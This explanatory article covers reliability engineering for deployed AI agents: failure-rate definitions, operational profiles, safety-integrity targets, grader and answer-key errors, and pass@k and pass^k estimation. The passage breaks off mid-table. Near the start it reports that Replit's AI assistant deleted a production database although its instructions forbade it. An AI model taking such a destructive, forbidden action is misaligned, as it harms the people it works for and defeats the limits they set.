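# Reliability engineering and failure-rate estimation for deployed AI systems

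## What reliability means for an AI system

Reliability engineering is the practice of estimating how often a system will fail in use and reducing that rate to a level its users can accept. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the process industries have done this for decades. Its extension to AI is recent, and much of the new work concerns agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions on someone's behalf, such as sending a payment or changing a file.

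An AI agent that can do a task may still be unreliable. One success shows that the agent is able to do the task, but to be reliable it must succeed nearly every time, including in situations unlike any in the tests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) contrasts several failures in use with the same agents' good results in internal evaluations. In one of these failures, Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database even though its instructions forbade it.

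*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the difference between what a model can do and what it does reliably with two hypothetical models that attempt ten tasks four times each. The first solves nine tasks on every attempt and the tenth on none, so a user soon learns which task not to give it. The second also solves nine tasks, but none of them on all four attempts, so a user can't count on it for any task. Real models fall in between. For the two strongest models in the comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the gap between the share of tasks solved at least once and the share solved every time was 9 to 11 percentage points on one version of the tasks. For the next three models, it was 24 to 26 points. On another version, where all five models could do fewer tasks, Sol's gap grew from 9 points to 27.

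### Faults, failures and how to count them

The usual vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. It defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, and a fault as the defect that causes it. A fault can lie dormant for years, so the number of known defects is a poor guide to the number of failures. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, cites a large database of problem reports from IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only roughly once in 5,000 years of operation.

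Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system follows its specification but the specification was wrong about the system's purpose. So for measurement, a failure is any outcome that breaks the stated requirement, whatever its cause.

NIST, the US standards institute, takes its definition of reliability from an international standard, under which a reliable item does what is required of it, without failing, for a stated period and "under given conditions". The conditions matter. Littlewood notes that people often speak of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in one particular environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Engineers use the term "operational profile" for the kinds of input a system receives in use and how often each occurs.

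For a system that handles separate pieces of work, the basic quantity is the failure probability: the chance that a request drawn from real use ends in failure. A request is one occasion on which someone asks the system to do something (safety engineers call it a demand). If q(x) is the share of requests of kind x in the operational profile, and f(x) is the chance that the system fails on a request of that kind, the failure probability p is the sum over all kinds:

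p = Σ q(x) · f(x)

A hypothetical agent handles 10,000 refund requests a day for an online shop, which allows at most one wrong payment per 1,000 requests. On the 1% of requests that involve two currencies, the agent pays the wrong amount one time in ten. On the rest it never fails. Its failure probability is therefore 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.001, which just meets the requirement. The agent's testers don't know about this pattern and have no reason to suspect currencies, so they must work from whatever requests they choose to try. The failure probability also depends on what customers request. If two-currency requests grew from 1% to 3% of the traffic, it would triple without any change in the agent.

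Some systems run continuously instead of handling separate requests. Engineers state the failure rate of an aircraft's flight control in failures per hour, and for a car they might use failures per mile. Flight control may have to meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, or one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood contrasts this with the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which acts only when the reactor needs it and had to fail no more than once in 1,000 requests.

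Counting failures per request suits separate tasks with a clear end, and counting them per hour suits continuous operation. Multiplying the failure probability per request by the number of requests per hour gives the failures per hour. The refund agent receives about 417 requests an hour, so its failure probability of 1 in 1,000 amounts to about 0.42 failures an hour, or ten wrong payments a day.

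### Counting in nines

Engineers often describe a success rate by its number of nines, so 99.9% is "three nines". Percentages this close to 100 look alike, and the differences between them are easier to see in the expected number of failures.

| Success rate | Failure probability | Expected failures in a million requests | Expected wrong payments at 10,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 100 a day |
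| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 a day |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 a day |
| 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 every ten days |

Each further nine removes nine tenths of the remaining failures. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has called this slow progress the "march of nines", which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) describes as every additional nine taking roughly equal engineering effort. Older evidence from conventional software is less encouraging. In one debugging project that Littlewood analyses, total test running time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 seconds, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 seconds. Testers meet the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. If AI systems behave the same way, later nines will take more effort than earlier ones.

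### Targets in safety engineering

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions on four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. A safety function is an action that keeps equipment safe, such as closing a valve when the pressure climbs too high. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) explains that the standard's per-request scale is for functions that have to act no more than once a year, such as a home smoke alarm, while its per-hour scale is for functions that act more often or work continuously.

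| Level | Acts at most once a year: average probability of dangerous failure per request | Acts more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | ≥ 10⁻⁵ to < 10⁻⁴ | ≥ 10⁻⁹ to < 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | ≥ 10⁻⁴ to < 10⁻³ | ≥ 10⁻⁸ to < 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | ≥ 10⁻³ to < 10⁻² | ≥ 10⁻⁷ to < 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | ≥ 10⁻² to < 10⁻¹ | ≥ 10⁻⁶ to < 10⁻⁵ |

Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* gives the same bands and defines a dangerous failure as one that could leave the safety system in a hazardous state or unable to act. Other summaries tend to compress the bands. For example, Rabanser and colleagues shorten SIL 4 to a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵, which is the lower limit of the per-request band, not the upper limit.

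The two scales roughly agree for a function that receives about one request a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a function that acts once a year and fails once in 10,000 requests fails about once in 10⁸ hours, close to the upper edge of SIL 4 on either scale. At higher traffic the scales quickly diverge. The refund agent acts 10,000 times a day, so the per-hour column would apply to it. Its failure rate of 1 in 1,000 requests is at the better end of SIL 2 in the per-request column, but it amounts to 0.42 failures an hour, some 40,000 times the upper limit of SIL 1. The standard was never meant for this agent, since a wrong refund endangers nobody, but the comparison shows that a borrowed SIL means little unless its unit is stated.

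For software, a SIL is a target that careful development supports, and nobody has necessarily measured whether the program meets it. In a draft of the first edition, the IEC (1997) accepted that engineers could calculate whether a system meets its target only for hardware failures. For design defects, which include all software faults, it prescribed qualitative techniques and judgement. The bands above come from Edition 2, the current one; according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, Edition 3 should appear in early 2027.

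Aviation's best-known number is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, this limit applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition, meaning each particular way the aircraft's systems could fail and kill several people. The British authorities derived the limit when certifying Concorde. They wanted the combined rate of all such conditions to stay below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour and assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred of them, so they set the limit for each at 10⁻⁹.

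The FAA adds that the figure is not a goal for the accident rate, and that meeting it is not enough, because no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable. The limits are looser for less severe conditions, on the order of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for hazardous ones and 10⁻⁵ for major ones. Whether testing can show that a system meets such small limits is a separate problem.

### How AI systems differ from conventional software

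If a conventional program fails on an input, it will fail on that input every time until someone repairs the fault. Littlewood explains that failures are still a matter of chance because nobody knows when an input that triggers the fault will next arrive. He concedes that some failures are hard to reproduce because they depend on factors such as what other programs on the same computer are doing. When failures are repeatable, f(x) in the formula above is 0 or 1 for each exact input, and all the uncertainty comes from q(x).

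A language model usually picks each word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so f(x) can take any value in between. *New Paper*, a summary by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan of their study for general readers, reports that agents often fail on repeated attempts at tasks they can solve, even under identical conditions. Passing a test once therefore no longer shows that the system will handle even that exact input correctly the next time. If a system pays a two-currency refund correctly nine times out of ten, someone who tries it once will probably see the correct payment and may well move on.

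Testers of an AI system also have a less complete specification to test against. A reactor protection system must act under a definite set of conditions. A shop's detailed refund rules can still leave open what its AI agent should do when a customer returns half of a gift that someone else bought with a voucher. Testers who work only from the written rules cannot recognise a failure in cases the rules omit.

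The inputs are also open-ended. The refund agent's customers can type anything, whereas Littlewood notes that the aircraft and nuclear industries have long been able to simulate operation accurately. The difference is one of degree, since testers cannot try every state of a complex aircraft system either. For such systems, the FAA accepts disciplined control over how engineers write, trace and verify requirements as a partial substitute for exhaustive testing. Engineers can apply much less of this control to a trained model, because its behaviour comes from training, not from individually written requirements.

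Models are also replaced often. Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models that three companies had released over 18 months, or about one per company every four months. Few deployers will adopt every model, but a system that runs for two years may well outlive several. For safety-critical software, Littlewood cautiously advises treating a program as new after every repair and counting only the failure-free running since then. Under that rule, none of the operating record from before a model change would count. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) manages this by listing, with each reliability claim about an agent, the changes that would invalidate it.

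### How much reliability is enough

Avižienis and colleagues call a system dependable if it avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable", and what is acceptable depends on the use. For Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, the main distinction is between augmentation, where a person reviews the output, and automation, where the system acts directly. They give augmentation tools a reliability "discount", meaning a lower reliability requirement.

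Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes to write a letter and two minutes to check one. If an assistant drafts 100 letters and gets 90 right, the clerk spends 200 minutes checking them all and 100 minutes rewriting the bad ones, compared with 1,000 minutes writing all 100 without the assistant. A 90% success rate is very useful in this case, provided that the clerk catches the ten bad letters and checking remains much faster than writing. Without the clerk, the ten bad letters would be sent. At the same success rate, an unattended refund agent making 10,000 payments a day would get 1,000 of them wrong.

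Some arrangements fall between these extremes. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes a typical progression: the agent first proposes actions for a person to decide on, then acts alone except at checkpoints before consequential steps, and finally acts freely within narrow permissions. The same agent needs more nines of reliability at each stage because people review less of its work before it takes effect.

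Rabanser and colleagues judge that unattended, high-stakes work requires three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%), though they did not derive this range from measurements. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure computer networks, adopts a firmer convention from telecommunications, under which an agent may damage an existing service no more than about once in 100,000 times. No existing system comes close to that standard, and an agent that improves from completing 95% of tasks to 97% is still far from deployable under it.

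The refund agent's limit is looser because its failures are cheaper. A shop can find a wrong payment in its financial records and correct it, and may decide that ten such errors a day cost less than the staff who would prevent them. If the same agent could also permanently close customers' accounts, the shop would have reason to set a much stricter limit for that action.

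## Deciding what counts as a failure and which inputs to test

Before running any tests, testers have to decide which outcomes count as failures, which requests to try and how to judge the results. A mistake in any of these decisions can distort the measured failure rate by a factor of ten or more.

### Defining a failure

The refund agent can go wrong in at least four ways. It can pay the wrong customer, pay the wrong amount, refuse a refund that is due, or answer too late. Suppose a typical day's 10,000 requests turn out as follows, with each request counted in at most one row.

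| Outcome | Severity | Requests a day | Failure rate if this row and those above it count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the wrong customer | Critical | 0 | 0% |
| Wrong amount | Serious | 10 | 0.1% |
| Unneeded refusal | Moderate | 300 | 3.1% |
| Late answer | Minor | 200 | 5.1% |

The same agent behaviour gives a failure rate anywhere from 0 to 5.1%, depending on the definition. The shop's limit of 1 in 1,000 covers only wrong payments, so the agent just meets it. An agent that refused every refund would also meet that limit, so the shop needs a second limit for refusals.

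Separate limits for each class of failure, like the FAA's, prevent a fall in minor failures from offsetting a rise in serious ones. Combining the classes into one weighted score might seem simpler, but it would allow this trade. Rabanser and colleagues use weights to grade how badly agents break rules, with 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If the shop gave refusals a weight of 0.5 and wrong amounts a weight of 1, 20 fewer refusals a day would cancel out a rise in wrong payments from 10 to 20. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but severe failures.

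The definition must also state the unit in which failures are counted. If an agent gives one wrong reply in a conversation of ten, that is one failure in ten replies, but the whole conversation counts as a failure if the unit is a conversation. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) uses a hypothetical assistant for billing disputes as an example. Its unit is one conversation, which ends when the assistant gives an adequate answer, hands the customer over to staff or reaches a length limit, or when the customer leaves. The testers must say in advance which of these endings are acceptable. The release rule specifies the customers it applies to and requires 95% confidence that the probability of a failure of severity 3 or higher is below 2.5%.

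Failures can go uncounted when the grading scheme has no category for them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A language model graded its test conversations on intent, brand voice and personalization, but had no category for errors in the order itself. In 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects, while the automatic release check flagged none. The model had often described order errors in its notes, but in a set of 220 conversations it filed 113 of the 114 notes about order confirmation or cart contents under brand voice. Adding categories would not have been enough for the release check to catch these errors, because it ignored the model's scores and reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules.

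### Building an operational profile

Software engineer John Musa's 1993 article, *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering*, described how to choose a realistic mix of tests. *Reliability Testing Strategy* (2016) outlines the steps in building a profile: listing the jobs the system does, merging or splitting them to suit the tests, and working out how often each occurs. For the refund agent, the jobs might be full returns, partial returns, damaged goods and lost parcels, and their shares would come from last month's log.

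Testers then need actual requests of each kind, and random sampling from real use also picks up kinds that are missing from everyone's list. If testers draw 2,000 requests at random from the log, about 20 will involve two currencies, and the agent will pay about two of those wrongly. If they write the requests themselves, they may well include none with a second currency, because nobody suspects that currencies matter.

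It also preserves the customers' own wording. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Testing only one tidy version of each request can therefore give a misleading result.

Zhao points out that logs may hold few examples of rare but important requests, that privacy rules restrict their use, and that users report only some problems. For example, a customer refunded too little will probably complain, but one refunded too much may not.

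Before launch, the new system has no logs. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, suggests estimating the profile from discussions with stakeholders and from development work, and testing against several profiles if necessary. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) adds market research and experience with similar software as sources, but warns that a test plan that is best for one profile can be poor for another. The shop has a better source than most in the refund emails its clerks have already handled, but these give only a first estimate because customers may write differently to a machine.

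The choice of profile can matter more than the choice of model. In an evaluation that Zhao describes, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's work resembles the first test and the rest resembles the second, these scores imply a success rate of 87%. With the proportions reversed, they imply 59%.

### Reweighting a test with the wrong mix

Testers often have good reasons to depart from the real mix. Suppose 5% of the shop's refund requests concern foreign orders, and a fifth of these involve two currencies, while domestic requests never do. Because consumer law differs abroad, the testers want to look closely at foreign orders. They draw 1,000 domestic and 1,000 foreign requests at random from the log and find 20 wrong payments, all in the foreign group.

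The raw failure rate is 20 in 2,000, or 1%, which is ten times the true figure. To correct it, the testers multiply each group's failure rate by the group's share of real use:

0.95 × (0 / 1,000) + 0.05 × (20 / 1,000) = 0.001

Equivalently, testers can weight each result by its group's share of real use divided by that group's share of the test. Foreign requests get a weight of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 and domestic ones 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. As Zhao notes, the same correction allows testers to deliberately try failure-prone inputs more often.

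Reweighting can't make up for a group with no tests, and its accuracy depends on the assumed shares. If foreign orders made up 8% of requests instead of 5%, the estimate would be 0.16%, and the agent would miss its target. The shop should therefore repeat the calculation before launch for every mix it considers plausible, and again if the mix changes later.

### Checking the grader

A grader, whether a person, a program or a model, can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm about a success. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that it flags. If p is the true failure probability, the failure rate that the testers observe is on average:

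observed failure rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

Suppose the refund agent's grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 10,000 runs the agent makes 10 wrong payments, and the grader flags 9 of them, along with about 100 of the 9,990 successful runs. The observed failure rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flagged runs are real failures. If the true rate doubled, the observed rate would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%, so the shop could hardly tell an agent that meets its limit from one that fails twice as often.

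*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether a grader overstates or understates a system's failure rate depends on how often the system actually fails. This grader overstates the rate for systems that fail less than about 9% of the time and understates it for worse systems. Imperfect graders therefore tend to make very reliable systems look worse than they are.

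If the testers know the grader's error rates, they can solve the equation for p. The result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening and which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes in terms of failures:

p = (observed failure rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

With the numbers above, this gives (0.0109 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or about 0.001.

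In practice, people have to estimate the error rates by checking a sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for instance, used a model to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. In a checked sample, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The correction for these errors applied the same rates to all 65,704 pairs, including pairs of comments by two human reviewers, although the checked sample contained none of those.

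Such a sample is far too small when failures are rare. If people check 1,000 successful refund runs, chance alone will typically shift their estimate of the false-alarm rate by about 0.3 percentage points, which is three times the failure probability they want to measure. An estimate of 1.2% instead of 1% would make the corrected failure probability negative. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the main test and the human checks, and they direct more checks to whichever kind of run adds more uncertainty, which for the refund agent is successful runs. The correction also doesn't work for a grader that flags nothing, as with the coffee agent, because the grader's output is the same for failed and successful runs.

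For rare failures, it is usually better to have people check every flagged run. In the example, they would check 109 runs, confirming 9 wrong payments and clearing 100 false alarms. One missed failure would remain among the 9,891 unflagged runs, and a modest random check would probably not find it. Testers can estimate how many failures the grader misses by giving it runs they have deliberately spoiled. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) evaluates graders this way, for example by deleting one line from a correct software patch or removing an agent's last change to a database. Real failures may be harder to spot than these artificial ones.

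### Combining human and model verdicts

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human verdicts with many model verdicts. People check a random sample of the runs, and the grader judges those and all the others. In the version that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes, the estimate is:

human failure rate in the sample + λ × (grader's failure rate on the other runs − grader's failure rate in the sample)

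The term in brackets shows whether the sample happened to contain more or fewer apparent failures than usual, and λ sets how much weight that term gets. At λ = 0, the grader has no effect on the estimate. In practice, λ is calculated with a formula that makes the estimate least variable.

Suppose the agent's true rate of unneeded refusals is 3%, and a grader has the same error rates as before. People check 500 random runs and find 18 unneeded refusals, or 3.6%. The grader flags 21 of those runs, or 4.2%, but only 3.7% of the runs people didn't check, so the sample probably contains somewhat more unneeded refusals than average. With λ = 1, the estimate is 3.6 + (3.7 − 4.2) = 3.1%.

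According to *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the method helps most when the model provides a very large number of verdicts and they are close to the human ones. Rare failures again limit the benefit. With unlimited graded runs, the example's grader could cut the variance of the estimate by about 65% for refusals, the same reduction as nearly tripling the number of human checks. For wrong payments, it could cut the variance by only about 7%, because false alarms far outnumber the few real failures.

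Testers also need fresh human checks of the grader when the model under test changes. Fiedler found that the grader Gemma 4 31B was much better at judging biology answers from Qwen 2.5 than from Gemma 3. Its sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate was 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 for Gemma 3. Correcting one model's score with the grader's error rates on another model can even reverse a comparison, making the more accurate model look clearly worse.

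### How good graders are

Model graders can match experts on some work. In *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (2026), three experts and a model rated 69 records of an agent's work. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of experts scored between 0.53 and 0.59, and the model scored between 0.55 and 0.64 with each expert. The model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, which was only moderately.

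Human verdicts are an imperfect standard. In *Catching One in Five*, two people independently reviewed the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and 8 conversations were on both lists. Most of the conversations that only one reviewer flagged had real defects that the other had missed.

*Veritas* reports that grading programs written by models err mainly by rejecting correct work. For a reliable system, this is more damaging than accepting incorrect work, because nearly all of the system's work is correct.

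### Errors in the answer key

An error in the answer key has the same effect as a false alarm, because it makes a correct result look like a failure. If the key is wrong for 2% of a benchmark's tasks, a system that really fails on 0.1% of tasks will seem to fail on about 2.1%. Most of the remaining failures on a nearly solved benchmark may therefore come from errors in the key.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found that such errors were common enough to hide real failures. After they revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong and ambiguous answers, the leading models of the time still failed some elementary maths problems.

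Checking every answer key by hand is slow. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for faulty keys in seven benchmarks by applying a statistical method to the answers of 114 models. The method estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. Of the questions it flagged, 81% had a wrong or debatable key, compared with 3% of the rest. The method is a good way to find errors, but the 3% among unflagged questions is still thirty times the failure rate that the refund shop allows.

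τ-bench, which simulates customer service and measures whether agents succeed repeatedly, has especially well-documented errors. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu et al., 2025) audited its airline and retail tasks. In one airline task, the answer key awards a $150 certificate for a delay, but the airline's policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. In other tasks, the customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the key accepts only one. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such errors capped scores at about 70% for the airline tasks and 92% for the retail tasks.

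They then corrected the keys and clarified the instructions, which changed the ranking of the models as well as their scores.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

These averages come from only three runs on 50 tasks, so small differences mean little, but GPT-5's move from last place to first is large.

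Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks because of these errors. The 13 agents on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the remaining 26 tasks have an average accuracy of 62%, while the average on its page for all 50 tasks is 44%. Calibration, which measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, averages 0.68 on the smaller set and 0.54 on the full one. Rabanser and colleagues explain that a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. The average safety score is also higher on the smaller set, at 0.92 against 0.89, but consistency across repeated runs is 0.52 on both. Some of these differences may arise because the remaining tasks are easier.

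Audits of the same tasks don't fully agree. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, judged 25 of the 50 airline tasks to be flawed, and their verdicts matched those of Cuadron and colleagues on 41 of the 50. Removing those 25 tasks raised the average chance that an agent succeeds on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Two models given the same job flagged 35 and 33 tasks, including several that the human auditors considered sound. Models are therefore useful for listing suspect tasks, but people still have to decide which ones are flawed.

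Errors in the answer key can also cause an agent's failures to be counted as successes. SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, uses automatic tests to judge whether a repair is correct. Zhang, Bai and colleagues recount that 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid repairs. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from those that passed the screening, but a later audit found that 26 of the 500 had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

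### How each mistake appears in the data

Because all of these mistakes distort the overall failure rate, evaluators can't identify which one occurred from that rate alone, but they often can with more detailed data.

| Mistake | Typical sign |
|---|---|
| The definition omits a kind of failure | Reviewers' notes describe problems that fit no category, or pile up in the vaguest one |
| The test mix differs from real use | Each kind of request fails as often in use as in the test, but the overall rates differ |
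| The kinds of request are too broad, or the test wording is unrealistic | The same kind of request fails more or less often in use than in the test, although the system has not changed |
| The grader raises false alarms | Failure rates level off at about the same value for all good systems, and people clear most of the flagged runs |
| The grader misses failures | Flags are rare or absent, but users complain or people find failures in unflagged runs |
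| The answer key is wrong | Almost every agent fails the task, or stronger agents fail it more often than weaker ones |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. For example, a task that almost every agent fails may simply be hard. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks with success rates below 5% and tasks on which stronger agents did worse, but they used these patterns only to develop their checks. They examined every task by hand before deciding which to exclude.

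## Measuring success over repeated attempts

A language model can succeed at a test item on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators often have it attempt each item several times. They call the item a task and each attempt a run. They commonly use three measures of success.

| Measure | Meaning | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | The average chance of success on a single attempt | How often does someone who asks once get a correct result? |
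| pass@k | The chance that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds | Can the agent do the task at all? |
| pass^k | The chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed | Can someone count on the agent every time? |

If an agent has the same chance p of success on every attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its chance of succeeding every time (pass^k) is p^k. With p = 0.8 and k = 3, pass@3 is 0.992 and pass^3 is 0.512. The gap widens as k grows. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an agent based on GPT-5 that attempted each of a set of desktop computer tasks ten times. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% all ten times.

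A customer asks for a particular refund only once, so pass@1 is the relevant measure for the shop's limit on wrong payments. If the test tasks match real use, the probability of failure is 1 − pass@1. The other two measures help explain the failures. pass^k also matters directly when an agent must repeat the same job, such as compiling the same report every night.

### Estimating the measures from a few runs

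Suppose an agent succeeds on c of n runs of a task. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the standard estimates for that task are:

pass@1 = c / n

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The last two formulas use every possible group of k runs. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 3, there are 120 groups of three, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120 = 0.467. Only two runs failed, so every group of three contains at least one success, and the estimate of pass@3 is 1.

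Cubing the observed success rate, which gives 0.8³ = 0.512, produces an estimate that is biased upward, or too high on average. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time has a true pass^2 of 0.25. In two runs, it has a 25% chance of no successes, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. Squaring the observed rate gives 0, 0.25 or 1 in these cases, which averages 0.375. Counting groups gives 0, 0 or 1, which averages the correct 0.25.

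A common shortcut for estimating the chance that an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts is to raise its observed success rate to the power of the number of attempts. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this can count the same successful run more than once. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) nevertheless uses the shortcut, with only five runs per task. For an agent whose true chance of success is 0.8, cubing the success rate from five runs gives 0.585 on average, but the true chance of three successes in three attempts is 0.512.

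The unbiased formula for pass^k needs at least k runs of each task. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that program business software, uses five runs and reports pass^5, so each task counts as 1 if all five runs succeed and as 0 otherwise. This score is a rough guide to any single task, because an agent that sometimes fails a task can still succeed five times in a row.

### Two agents with the same average

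Evaluators calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results, because raising the average success rate to the power k would hide how the failures are spread across tasks.

| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | Always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the rest |
| pass@1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | Almost 1 | 0.90 |
| pass^8 | 0.43 | 0.90 |

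The erratic agent can already do every task, so its developers need to find out what goes wrong on some runs and make its behaviour more stable. If someone notices a failure, trying again will usually work. Trying again doesn't help the steady agent, which needs a better model, a missing tool or more information to do the tasks it fails. Otherwise, its users must give those tasks to someone else.

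For all other agents with independent runs, pass^k falls between these extremes of pass@1 raised to the power k and pass@1. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical tasks with several stages, found both kinds of failure in one model. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 31% every time. It never solved any of the 18 tasks in another group.

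The refund agent is consistent on most requests but erratic on the 1% that involve two currencies. In a test of 1,000 typical requests, one attempt at each will probably reveal only one wrong payment. With eight attempts at each, about six of the ten or so two-currency requests will have at least one wrong payment, which makes the pattern much easier to spot.

Comparing the three measures before and after further training can also show what the training changed. Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen-3.8-27b on about 500 business tasks before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success. Average pass@1 rose in all five business areas, by 4 to 14.5 percentage points. There was no clear difference in pass@k at k = 5 and almost none at k = 20, but pass^k was higher. The training had mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already do sometimes. Of 104 banking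 tasks, 69 had a higher observed success rate after training and 28 had a lower one, though some of these changes may be due to chance.

### Why more runs do not replace more tasks

Repeating a task gives a better estimate of success on that task, but no information about tasks outside the test. If testers pick tasks at random and run each one equally often, the uncertainty in their estimate of pass@1 is:

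variance = (between-task variance + within-task variance / runs per task) / number of tasks

Between-task variance measures how much the chance of success, p, differs from one task to another. Within-task variance measures how much the result of a single run varies on the same task, and equals the average of p(1 − p) across tasks. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is the square root of the whole expression. Adding tasks reduces both parts of the expression, while adding runs per task reduces only the within-task part.

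Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with 20 simulated tasks whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 20 runs of each task, the correct standard error of the average success rate is 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gives 0.025, which makes the result look almost three times as precise as it is.

The formula also shows how best to spend a fixed number of runs. With success probabilities spread in the same way, 400 runs give these standard errors:

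| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.068 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.035 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.025 |

The value for 20 tasks differs slightly from Milletarì and Kundu's 0.073 because they estimated theirs from one simulated sample. Even with unlimited runs on 20 tasks, the standard error would fall only to 0.065.

An interval for an agent's performance on a fixed set of tasks doesn't need to include the variation between tasks. *BC-Bench* calculates this kind of interval from the differences between its five runs of the same task set. The interval is valid for comparing agents on that set, but too narrow for predicting how they would do on new tasks.

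The number of different tasks also affects the chance of seeing a rare failure. Suppose the refund agent's testers can do 1,000 runs. If they try 1,000 different requests, they have a 63% chance of seeing at least one wrong payment. If they try 100 requests ten times each, the chance falls to 48%. In 37% of such samples, none of the 100 requests involves two currencies, so repeating them would not reveal the problem. A sensible plan is to try many requests once and then repeat a smaller number to see which results vary.

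### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues argue that repeated success is only one part of reliability. They divide reliability into four dimensions, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and measure these dimensions with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail |
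| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
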